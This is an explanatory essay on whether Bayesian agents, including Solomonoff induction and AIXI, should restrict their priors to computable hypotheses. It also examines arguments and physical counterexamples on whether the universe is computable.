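# Should Bayesian agents consider only computable hypotheses?

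## What does it mean to restrict a Bayesian agent to computable hypotheses?

In Bayesian epistemology, a rational agent holds degrees of belief in a set of hypotheses and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Those rules do not determine which hypotheses the agent should start with. One candidate comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. It is the set of all hypotheses whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on roughly that set in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions to obtain AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Defenders of restricting agents to computable hypotheses think the restriction leaves out nothing that matters. Critics answer that computability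 limits what people and machines can work out, which is no reason to think the world has the same limit.

### The agent and its prior

In the usual setting, an agent sees a sequence of binary digits one at a time and, before seeing each digit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Anything a person could store in a computer file fits this format, so this simple setting loses little generality.

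A hypothesis is a probability distribution, or measure, over all possible sequences of observations. It can be written as a function μ that gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because a sequence that begins with x must continue with either a 0 or a 1. For example, the hypothesis that the observations are flips of a fair coin gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The hypothesis that every observation is a 1 puts all of its probability on a single sequence.

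Before any data arrive, the agent gives each hypothesis μᵢ a prior weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. Once it has seen the string x, Bayes' rule yields the new weights:

w(i | x) = w(i) μᵢ(x) / Σⱼ w(j) μⱼ(x)

A Bayesian agent updates its belief in each hypothesis according to the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, a fair coin with prior 0.9 and "nothing but 1s" with prior 0.1. Five 1s in a row have probability 1/32 under the first and 1 under the second, so the agent's belief in the second rises to 0.78. After ten 1s it reaches 0.99. If the source then switches to 0 and stays there, the first 0 refutes "nothing but 1s". Only the fair coin is left, so the agent will always give the next 0 a probability of one half, however many 0s it sees. The hypothesis "ten 1s, then only 0s" fits every digit, but its prior was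 zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, no evidence can raise its probability above zero.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) observe in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis with zero prior may as well be deleted from the set. Restricting an agent to computable hypotheses therefore means giving every other hypothesis a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

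### Why the agent must leave something out

An agent cannot give every hypothesis a positive weight, because there are too many hypotheses. The weights add up to 1, so at most two hypotheses can have a weight of 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have a weight of 1/n or more. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some n, so going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on puts all the hypotheses with positive weight into a numbered list. Mathematicians call a set countable if its members fit into such a list. The set of all hypotheses is not countable. Even the hypotheses about the bias of a coin cannot be listed, because there is one for each real number between 0 and 1, and no list contains all of those numbers.

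Statisticians often avoid this difficulty by spreading belief smoothly over a continuum, so that each interval of biases has positive probability although no single bias does. This works for a family of hypotheses with a few adjustable parameters. It fails when belief is spread evenly over all possible sequences, because that mixture is equivalent to a fair coin, so past observations never change its predictions. As Leon Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an agent that takes its whole history to be uniformly random cannot learn anything from it.

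Even a cleverer prior fails on some sequences. For any prediction method, there is a sequence in which the method gives every digit a probability of one half or less, so it never learns to predict that sequence. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) concludes that an agent can learn only under some assumption about which sequences it will meet, and he follows the philosopher Colin Howson in locating a Bayesian's assumption in the prior. A Bayesian therefore has to choose among assumptions, one of which is that the source is computable.

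### What a program can express

Alan Turing gave the word "computable" an exact meaning in 1936. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a clerk who mechanically follows instructions with pencil and paper. The paper is an endless tape of squares, each with one symbol on it, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step it reads the symbol on the current square and looks up that symbol and its own state in a finite table to find which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. If it reaches a halting state, whatever is on the tape is its output, but it may also run forever. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine as part of its input and imitates it, much as an ordinary computer runs whatever program is installed on it.

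An infinite sequence is computable if some program, given any position n, returns the nth digit. The binary digits of π, for example, form a computable sequence. Most real numbers have no finite expansion, so a real number is called computable if some program, given any s, returns a fraction within 2⁻ˢ of it. A computable measure is a hypothesis μ for which a single program, given any finite string x and any s, returns a fraction within 2⁻ˢ of the probability μ(x).

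A program is a finite string of symbols, and one can list all finite strings in order of length. Each computable measure has at least one program in that list. So there are only countably many computable measures, and a prior can give all of them positive weight.

Sterkenburg describes the class of computable hypotheses as both very small and very large. It is a tiny part of the class of all measures, yet it contains every hypothesis anyone could specify in enough detail to calculate its probabilities. It includes a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a weather model with random disturbances if its equations and noise are computable. The standard example of something outside the class comes from the halting problem. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the nth digit of a sequence is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This sequence is well defined,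 but Turing proved that no program can produce it.

Howson objected that the restriction is arbitrary, since ordinary statistics routinely deals with uncountably many hypotheses. For example, a coin's unknown bias could be any real number between 0 and 1. Most of these numbers are uncomputable, so a restricted agent gives zero weight to most of the possible biases. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but the restriction matters less than it suggests. Laplace's treatment of the unknown coin, which spreads belief evenly over all biases, gives a string with s ones and f zeros the probability s! f! / (s + f + 1)!, which is easy to compute. Averaging over the whole continuum of biases therefore gives a single computable measure, which the restricted agent can include as one hypothesis. The agent still cannot include the hypothesis that the bias is exactly some particular uncomputable number.

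### From a mixture to Solomonoff's universal distribution

Let μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on be a list of all computable measures, and let w be a prior that gives each of them a positive weight. The agent's overall probability for a string x is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x)

and its probability that the next digit is a 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x). This is the Bayesian mixture over the class. Its most useful property is immediate from the formula. All the terms are positive or zero, so the sum cannot be smaller than any one of them:

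ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x) for every string x and every i.

For each hypothesis in the list, the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called dominance. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses it and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to derive that if the data come from any measure in the list, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This guarantee is called universal reliability, where "universal" means all computable sources and no others.

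A list of all computable hypotheses exists mathematically, but no program can print it, because that would require separating the programs that always return an answer from those that get stuck on some input. Solomonoff avoided this problem by including the programs that get stuck, an approach that the Russian mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous.

Take a universal machine that reads its input from left to right and writes output digits that it can never erase. Flip a coin to decide each digit of the input. The universal distribution M gives to a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. As a formula,

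M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x and which would no longer produce x if one cut off their last digit. The exponent is there because a particular program of length 10 turns up in the coin flips with probability 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and one of length 20 with a probability of about one in a million. Strings with short programs therefore get high probability.

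M is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, because M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). The difference is the probability of inputs that make the machine write x and then loop forever without writing more.

M is not computable either, but it is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below. The program runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−length(p)) to a running total whenever an input p produces a string that begins with x. The total never decreases and approaches M(x) in the limit, but the program gives no indication of how far below M(x) the total still is.

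Lang explains why this construction is a Bayesian prior over hypotheses, though it doesn't look much like one. The input to the universal machine begins with a description of some particular machine, and the rest serves as that machine's input. Random input therefore picks a machine at random, favoring those with shorter descriptions, and runs it on random bits. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some machine run on random bits, so M is a weighted average of all these semimeasures, which include the computable measures. In the version that Rathmanner and Hutter use, the weight of a hypothesis μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Their mixture and M agree up to a constant factor. Hence M dominates every computable measure μ, meaning that it assigns each string at least roughly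 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns it.

### How fast the predictions converge

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M learns any computable source, and he put a number on the total error. Suppose that the data come from a computable measure μ that the agent does not know. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give, the bound is

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1).

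The inner sum adds up the squared differences between the agent's probability and the true one for both possible next digits, E stands for the average over the data that μ might produce, and the outer sum runs over all times t from the first digit to infinity. O(1) is a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine but not on μ. (Counting only the error on the digit 1 would halve the K(μ) ln 2.)

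The proof relies mainly on dominance. Since M(x) is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, for x of any length. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction. On average, each term equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is always at least as large as the squared error, so the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite future has the same bound.

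For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound on total expected squared error is about 693, ignoring the constant. Even in an infinite sequence, the expected squared error can therefore reach 0.01 at no more than about 69,300 steps. This is a strong guarantee from a weak assumption, but it has gaps. It doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. A source can behave one way for a million steps and then change, and if a program can describe the change, the whole history still counts as one computable measure with a somewhat larger K. The constant can also be arbitrarily large, because any string, however complex, has a very short program on some universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are unnatural, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition here.

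The theorem concerns only predictions. An agent can come to predict as well as the true measure while still spreading its belief over many programs that agree about the data.

### Chance and uncomputability

An agent restricted to computable hypotheses can still believe that the world is random. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair is computable, because a program can calculate the probability it gives to any finite sequence of tosses. Yet if the coin is fair, an infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero of being computable. Any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, because its first n tosses have probability 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. There are only countably many computable sequences, so the probability that the coin produces any of them is also zero. With probability 1, then, no program could generate the sequence of tosses.

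The hypothesis that a coin is fair is easy to compute. A program takes a string of flips, counts its n digits and returns the string's probability, 2⁻ⁿ. The restriction requires these probabilities to be computable, but the sequence of outcomes need not be. An agent that uses M and watches a fair coin won't be able to tell which side will come up next, but its probability for heads will settle at one half, which is correct.

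In hindsight, a hypothesis that specified the exact sequence of tosses in advance would have predicted far better, and a restricted agent gives that hypothesis zero weight. But no one could have avoided this loss. As Sterkenburg notes, the true probabilities are the best predictions in expectation, and someone who named one sequence beforehand would have been wrong with probability 1.

The agent does exclude hypotheses such as one about a printer connected to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines, for any program, whether it ever stops. If the oracle works through all programs in order, the printout is uncomputable, as the coin's record almost surely is. But the printout follows a definite rule that a person could state and believe, and an agent restricted to computable measures has no hypothesis that matches that rule.

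### Two Church-Turing theses and two defences

Two claims bear on whether such a printer could exist, which is a separate question from the mathematics so far. People often confuse the two claims because they share a name.

The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever can be worked out by following a rule mechanically. No one can prove it, since "following a rule mechanically" is an informal notion, but it has good support. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing proposed quite different definitions of computability that turned out to be equivalent, and nobody has found a mechanical procedure that a Turing machine could not carry out. Turing also argued more directly that a clerk's work can be broken down into steps small enough for the machine to carry out each one.

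The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim about nature that a Turing machine can compute or simulate anything a physical process does. Finding a crystal whose flashes spelled out the halting sequence would refute this thesis. It would not refute the original thesis, which is about what a person or machine can compute by following a rule, because the crystal is not following one.

Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church-Turing thesis to argue that the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". Sterkenburg correctly objects that this does not follow from the thesis. The original thesis implies only that an environment is computable if someone could calculate its probabilities by following a rule. Concluding that every environment is computable requires a bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis that covers everything nature does. Rathmanner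 and Hutter also say that every known physical system is computable, but that is a separate premise that needs its own evidence.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg sorts the possible defences of the restriction accordingly. One defence is that the restricted agent is reliable, because it will converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable source. He argues that anyone who calls this reliability truly universal is committed to the view that people only ever encounter computable sources, perhaps on the basis of the physical thesis. He calls this view "a stance that is hard to evaluate", and cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that hamper statisticians.

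Schervish's joke also points to the other defence, since statisticians are subject to computability restrictions. Suppose that every prediction method anyone could use is computable. Then we can ask for universal optimality: on every sequence, whatever its source, the agent should do nearly as well as any of those methods. This defence relies mainly on the original thesis and doesn't depend on the physics of the source. The mathematics hardly changes. Every measure yields a prediction method through its conditional probabilities, so the list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ can be read as a list of prediction methods instead of a list of ways the world might be. The weight w(i) is then the agent's initial degree of trust in a method, and dominance keeps the agent's total loss within a constant of each method's.

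Sterkenburg compares the move to an argument that the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made in the 1930s. Reichenbach gave up on proving that induction must succeed and tried instead to show that it succeeds if any method does. He imagined a blind man lost in the mountains who feels out a path with his stick. The man has no assurance that the path leads to safety, but if there is a way out, he will find it with the stick.

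Reichenbach's version did not work, and the computable one has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that every prediction method is an explicit set of instructions, which goes beyond the original thesis. Second, it compares the agent only with computable rivals, although neither ξ nor M is computable.

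## Is the physical world computable, and could we find out?

If the physical world is computable, an agent restricted to computable hypotheses has the true one on its list, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to whatever the agent observes. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every known physical system is computable because the world follows precise rules, though not necessarily deterministic ones. They acknowledge that a computation has to finish, and that it may not finish on the infinite sets and endless expansions found in mathematics. They reply that the universe is fundamentally finite, so this problem seldom arises in physics. They don't argue for this finiteness, and most of the proposed counterexamples to a computable world rely on something infinite.

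The name "physical Church-Turing thesis" has been used for claims of very different strength. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists a version on which every aspect of every real system is computable, a weaker one on which a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and a modest one about the functions that physical computing devices compute. It adds that nobody knows which of these, if any, is correct.

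The restricted agent needs only that the probabilities of its observations form a computable measure. A world can meet this condition even if some questions about it are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the grid will ever settle down. But a program can compute the grid's state after any number of steps, so an agent that watches the grid never sees anything uncomputable. A counterexample must therefore make the probabilities of observations uncomputable, which is harder than finding an undecidable question in physics.

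### The case for a computable world

Some of the support comes from theoretical designs for computers based on different kinds of physics. Borsten and Kim (2026) review several in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. Idealized billiard balls that bounce off one another can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and so can quantum circuits, though quantum computers are probably much faster at some tasks. Borsten and Kim also observe that each physical theory has its own physical Church-Turing thesis, which could be true for one theory and false for another.

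Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, tried in 1980 to derive the thesis for machines from general principles. He considered deterministic devices that operate in discrete steps. He required that a device have a finite description, that its parts nest only to a limited depth and come in a bounded number of kinds, and that each part's next state depend only on its immediate neighbourhood. The last requirement comes from physics, because if signals have a maximum speed and parts a minimum size, only a bounded number of parts can influence any one part during a step. Gandy proved that any device that meets these requirements can compute only what a Turing machine can.

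His theorem covers machines with any number of parts working in parallel, which Turing's analysis of a clerk did not. But it assumes that the machine is discrete and deterministic, so it does not cover continuous fields or quantum chance. Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum factoring algorithm, objected similarly to a later derivation by Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich. Their axioms leave out probabilistic and quantum computation, so he called them false in the real world, though he thought the thesis itself was probably true. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025) replies that the axioms were meant to support the classical thesis, while Shor had the physical one in mind. That seems right, but it leaves the physical thesis without a derivation.

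Another argument starts from a limit on how much information fits into a region of space, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes. In the form that Borsten and Kim use, a system of diameter D and energy E has at most N distinguishable states, where ln N is about πED in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere one metre across, this comes to about 10⁴³ bits. Because this number is finite, one could in principle list all the states and write the laws of motion as a table, and any table with finitely many whole-number entries is computable.

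This argument has gaps too. In a quantum world the table's entries would have to include probabilities, which are real numbers and could be uncomputable, as a coin's bias could be. The limit also applies to only one region at a time. In an infinite universe, each region could have its own finite table even if no program produces all the tables, just as the halting sequence is uncomputable even though every finite piece of it is computable. Borsten and Kim also point out that the limit is guaranteed only if certain unproven conjectures about quantum gravity hold.

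In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber assumes that the history of the universe has a finite description. He does so because he prefers simple, describable explanations, and he says that no physical evidence counts against the assumption. He admits that it is a major inductive bias. But a history can be describable in his sense without being computable. He calls a history describable if some program generates it, even if the program goes back to correct each digit a finite number of times. Such a history is called limit computable, because the program's guesses eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have. One of his own examples is a universe whose noise is the halting sequence. A program can generate this noise by guessing that every program runs forever and correcting the nth digit if the nth program stops. Schmidhuber's assumption therefore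 gives no reason to restrict an agent to computable measures.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

The best-known counterexample concerns the wave equation, which describes sound and light in three dimensions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start with a computable shape and later have an uncomputable one. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) states a more specific version, in which the initial shape is computable and has continuous slopes, but the wave's height at a particular computable point and time is not a computable number.

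A simplified construction shows how this happens. Suppose the medium starts at rest and its initial height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. If waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time t is

u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. The wave from the whole sphere of radius t arrives at the centre at once, and the slope of the initial shape matters as well as its height. A function can have computable values and an uncomputable slope.

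To build one, run all programs in parallel and let a(i) be the number of the ith program that stops. For each i, add a ripple to f near r = 1. Give it a height of zero and a slope of 2^(−a(i)) at r = 1 itself, and a width of about 2^(−i). The ripples get lower at a known rate, since none can be much higher than its width, so a program can calculate f to any precision by adding up enough of them. The slopes do not shrink at a known rate. Program number 3 might run for a billion years before it stops, and its ripple would then add 1/8 to the slope long after the total seemed settled. At time 1 the height at the centre is

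u(0, 1) = Σᵢ 2^(−a(i)).

The kth binary digit of this number shows whether program k halts. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), Pour-El and Richards built their initial shape from a number of the same form.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on how one represents functions. A program that computes f gives its heights but need not give its slopes. If an initial condition must come with a program for its slopes too, wave propagation turns computable data into computable waves. This requirement is natural because a wave's energy depends on its slopes. A general theorem of Pour-El's, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* applies to this case, explains why the representation matters. A linear operation of the relevant kind preserves computability exactly when it is bounded, meaning that a small change in the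 input causes at most a proportionally small change in the output. Wave propagation is unbounded if one measures a change by its greatest height, because low but steep ripples can focus into a tall peak, but it is bounded if one measures the change by its energy.

Even without this reply, the theorem would not give anyone an uncomputable record. The ripples have to become arbitrarily narrow. If the ith ripple is 2^(−i) metres wide, the 34th is narrower than an atom and the 116th is narrower than the Planck length, a scale at which physicists doubt that ordinary notions of distance apply. Also, whoever prepares the wave has to know that a program stops before adding its ripple, so they will only ever have added finitely many ripples, which give a computable wave. Pour-El and Richards proved that an equation of physics can fail to preserve computability when applied to exact, infinitely detailed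 functions.

### Constants and starting points with infinitely many digits

The wave's height was uncomputable even though the initial data were computable. A simpler possibility is that one of a theory's constants is uncomputable from the start. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, and physicists treat it as a real number. Almost all of its possible values are uncomputable, as with the bias of a coin.

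Physicists know the fine-structure constant to about ten digits, or 33 bits, and any fraction that agrees with those digits gives the same predictions at today's precision. Better experiments will add digits, but never all of them. An agent can also average over the possible values, as Laplace did for a coin of unknown bias, and learn each further digit as fast as experiments reveal it.

Some processes reveal digits faster. One such process starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping the whole part each time. Recording whether x is at least 1/2 before each doubling gives the binary digits of the starting value, one per step. Chaotic systems such as the weather amplify small differences in roughly this way, so a computable law can produce an uncomputable record if the exact starting point has an infinite, uncomputable sequence of digits.

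A fair coin can also produce uncomputable digits, and if a starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its binary digits have exactly the same distribution as coin flips. An uncomputable starting value or constant is a problem for the restriction to computable hypotheses only if its digits follow a pattern that no computable measure captures, as the digits of the wave's height do. Nothing in known physics specifies such a number. A body with infinitely many readable digits would also exceed Bekenstein's limit.

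### Infinite computing time in a finite life

Machines more powerful than Turing machines are logically possible. Suppose a computer takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in one second, so it can determine whether a program ever stops by running it for that second and checking whether it stopped. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the name "maximality thesis" to the claim that machines can generate only computable functions. According to *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025), he considers the thesis false of machines in other possible worlds and holds that only its truth in the actual world is in dispute.

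General relativity seems to make something similar possible without a computer that speeds up forever. The time that passes for a traveller depends on the route, so two travellers who part and meet again may have aged differently. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime the difference can be infinite. Such a spacetime contains a path on which a clock would tick forever, and a single event from which one can look back on the whole path. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes a toy example in which John Earman and John Norton take flat spacetime, remove one point, and stretch lengths and times without limit near the gap. A computer that heads for the missing point has infinite time on the way.

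To solve the halting problem, an observer sends a computer along the endless path to run the program and send a signal if the program stops. The observer reaches the special event in a finite time. If a signal has arrived by then, the program stops; otherwise, it runs forever. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, by Etesi and Németi, applies the same method in the spacetime of a rotating black hole to check whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The computer lists the consequences of the axioms and signals if it finds a contradiction. An observer who receives no signal has to trust that the computer kept working for an infinite time.

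These spacetimes are exact solutions of Einstein's equations, and Borsten and Kim mention some familiar examples, including rotating charged black holes and anti-de Sitter space. So the physical Church-Turing thesis appears to fail for general relativity taken on its own. One reason to doubt that the thesis fails in the actual universe is that no Malament-Hogarth spacetime is globally hyperbolic, which means that a complete description of such a universe at one time would not determine the rest of its history. Roger Penrose conjectured that physically reasonable spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) derives a converse, that every spacetime that is not globally hyperbolic has a generalized form of the Malament-Hogarth property.

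Borsten and Kim add an argument from quantum theory. The simplest case is in flat space, where the observer can gain on a computer left at home by accelerating away and coming back younger. Quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat, an effect named after William Unruh, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, and the computer's running time is α times the time τ that passes for the observer, then

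ln α ≤ πTτ

in units that also set Boltzmann's constant to 1. They find bounds of similar form in anti-de Sitter space and around black holes, where other quantum effects play the part of the Unruh heat.

The bound permits very large speed-ups but not infinite ones. An observer who can tolerate room temperature could gain a speed-up by a factor of e to the power 10¹⁴ in a single second, although this would need an acceleration nearly 10²² times that of gravity on Earth. A finite speed-up does not solve the halting problem, because a program that has not stopped after a finite number of steps might still stop later. The argument assumes that the observer and computer are solid bodies rather than pure information travelling as light, and it relies on today's incomplete combination of quantum theory and gravity, so it is good evidence against these computers but not a proof.

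### The undecidable spectral gap

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine, for every material, whether a spectral gap remains as the system grows without limit. The spectral gap is the energy needed to raise a quantum system from its lowest-energy state, the ground state, to the next state up. Whether a gap remains determines much about how a material behaves at low temperatures. For each whole number n, the paper constructs a square lattice of particles where each particle interacts only with its neighbours, in the same way everywhere. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, the infinite lattice has a gap of at least 1. If the machine runs forever, there is no gap, and the possible energies form a continuum above the ground state.

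The proof encodes the whole history of the machine's computation in the ground state and adds energy if the machine halts. With only one copy of the machine, this extra energy fades to nothing as the lattice grows. The proof therefore covers the lattice with a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of unlimited size, and places a copy of the machine along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, it halts in every large enough square. The number of those squares grows with the area of the lattice, so the extra energy does too.

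The theorem concerns an infinite lattice, and laboratories contain only finite ones. The energies of a finite lattice are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a computer can calculate to any precision, given enough time. The undecidability still matters for finite lattices, although *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions a critic who concluded that it is meaningless. Cubitt and colleagues show that a growing lattice can look gapless up to some size and then suddenly acquire a gap, and that no program can calculate that size from the description of the particles. Physicists who extrapolate from small samples to large ones can therefore go wrong without warning. But nobody could use such a material as a halting oracle. A sample of a given size only has room for computations of a given length, so measuring its gap reveals no more than running the program for that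 long.

Cubitt and colleagues called their models highly artificial and did not know whether the result would survive small changes. It does not survive them in a later version of the theorem, about chains of particles, which Angelo Lucia helped to prove in 2020. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) explains why. In the original chain model, markers divide the chain into segments, each with room for one run of the machine. Each marker raises the energy, and the segment beside it lowers the energy by the same amount, apart from a tiny surplus that favours segments of the right length. This surplus is below 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of w particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small extra energy ε to each marker. For all segments beyond a certain length, ε exceeds the surplus, so it makes no difference whether the machine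 halts in them. Checking a finite number of chain lengths then settles whether there is a gap. If ε is a billionth of the model's unit of energy, it exceeds the surplus in every segment of five or more particles. No real chain would match the original model that exactly. They leave the two-dimensional case open, because the tile pattern there is much more rigid and no comparably simple change seems likely to disrupt it.

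The marker construction also depended on the chain having ends, so the undecidability might have been an effect of the boundary. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, defined the gap for an infinite system with no boundary and found that it is still undecidable. They also give an algorithm that calculates upper bounds arbitrarily close to the true gap. No algorithm can do the same from below, and none can determine in general how close an upper bound is. Solomonoff's M is the reverse case, since it can be approximated from below but not from above. So infinite systems have well-defined physical properties that are uncomputable, but an observer with a finite sample and finite time never measures one exactly.

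### From undecidable questions to an uncomputable universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) go much further, arguing that a purely algorithmic theory of everything is impossible and that the universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules of inference. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, some true statements in the theory's language have no proof. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete theory must include a non-algorithmic "truth predicate" that operates in nature itself. They count the undecidability of the spectral gap and similar results as empirical support.

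Redden objects that this confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. Gödel's theorem also applies to axioms that describe the Game of Life, yet a cheap computer can run the Game of Life. It can compute each state from the previous one without proving anything about the distant future. The universe would be uncomputable only if some step in its evolution depended on the answer to an undecidable question. The objection succeeds, but Redden weakens it by citing the Church-Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown that such steps are physically possible. The physical form of that thesis is the claim in dispute, so it can't be assumed here.

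Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem of Chaitin's that they rely on. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain constant. They take this to mean that every sentence whose complexity exceeds that constant is undecidable, but "A or not A" has a short proof however complex A is.

### What evidence could decide?

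Suppose physicists found a crystal whose flashes seemed to follow the halting sequence. They could check a flash by running the corresponding program until it stopped, but they could check a missing flash only if someone had proved that the program runs forever. Even if a million digits passed every available check, the world could still be computable, because a program that stores those digits in a table would print the same record. The same is true of any finite record, and people only ever have finite ones. Data also cannot establish that the world is computable, since every finite record is the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences.

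Evidence still matters. Scientists never choose between theories by fit alone, and the table is a poor theory because it is as long as the data and predicts nothing about the next flash. The halting rule is short and makes a definite prediction. A more serious rival is that the crystal contains a very fast ordinary computer that stops checking each program after some huge number of steps. If the crystal responded correctly to a program that halts later than that, the physicists could keep this theory only by raising the number, and they could go on raising it forever. At some point most people would reasonably accept the halting rule, though no single observation would have forced them to. An agent that gave the rule a prior of zero could never accept it.

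If a well-tested theory implied an uncomputable process, physicists would also have some reason to believe in the process without observing it directly. That reason can be weak. General relativity has passed tests from the orbit of Mercury to gravitational waves, and some of its solutions, including one for rotating black holes, would allow observers to solve the halting problem. But none of those tests reached the interior of a rotating black hole, where the theory leaves out quantum effects that probably matter, so they provide little evidence that an observer there could solve it.

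Robert Geroch and James Hartle described a stronger case in 1986. In some approaches to quantum gravity, as *Goedel and Physics* recounts, the predicted value of a measurable quantity is a sum of terms that no program can list. People could still test such a theory by proving what the first digits of a prediction are, comparing them with an experiment, and looking for a new proof when experimenters had measured more digits. No theory has done this yet, but if one kept passing such tests while its computable rivals needed repeated correction, that would be evidence that the world is uncomputable.

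The evidence on the other side is also weaker than Rathmanner and Hutter suggest. Physicists have no computable theory of everything. Their theories of particular domains are very accurate but do not fit together where gravity is strong and distances are tiny, and they establish only that some phenomena within the universe are computable. Moreover, people can test and use a theory only if they can calculate with it, so the theories scientists keep will nearly always be computable, even in an uncomputable universe, as long as it is regular enough for anyone to learn about it. We should therefore expect computable physics to succeed in either case, and its success favours a computable world only slightly.

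Nobody has found a natural process that behaves like an oracle, giving reliable answers that no chain of simple computable steps could explain. That is some evidence that the physical world is computable, but an uncomputable process might not look like an oracle. Physicists treat the timing of radioactive decays as pure chance with computable probabilities. Schmidhuber thinks a short, fast program generates it and people have not yet noticed the pattern. The decays could equally come from an uncomputable source whose departures from pure chance are too subtle for any program to exploit. They would then look like ordinary noise in every test a computer can run.

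## Does the world's computability matter if every reasoner is computable?

No finite record can settle whether the world is computable. Under the defence based on universal optimality, the agent wouldn't need to know, because its list would only have to contain every method that could compete with the agent.

Schervish's remark about nature and statisticians, which points towards this defence, appeared in a published comment on Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). Dawid judged forecasts, such as weather forecasts, by their calibration. For example, it should snow on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance of snow. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion must eventually agree, and he proposed treating the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities.

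### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a thread on a logic mailing list, Dai (2009) objected that Solomonoff's universal distribution M assumes a computable universe for no good reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied that M doesn't assume this. "It's trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe," he wrote. People can reason about things they believe to be uncomputable, but if their reasoning is computable, M includes it.

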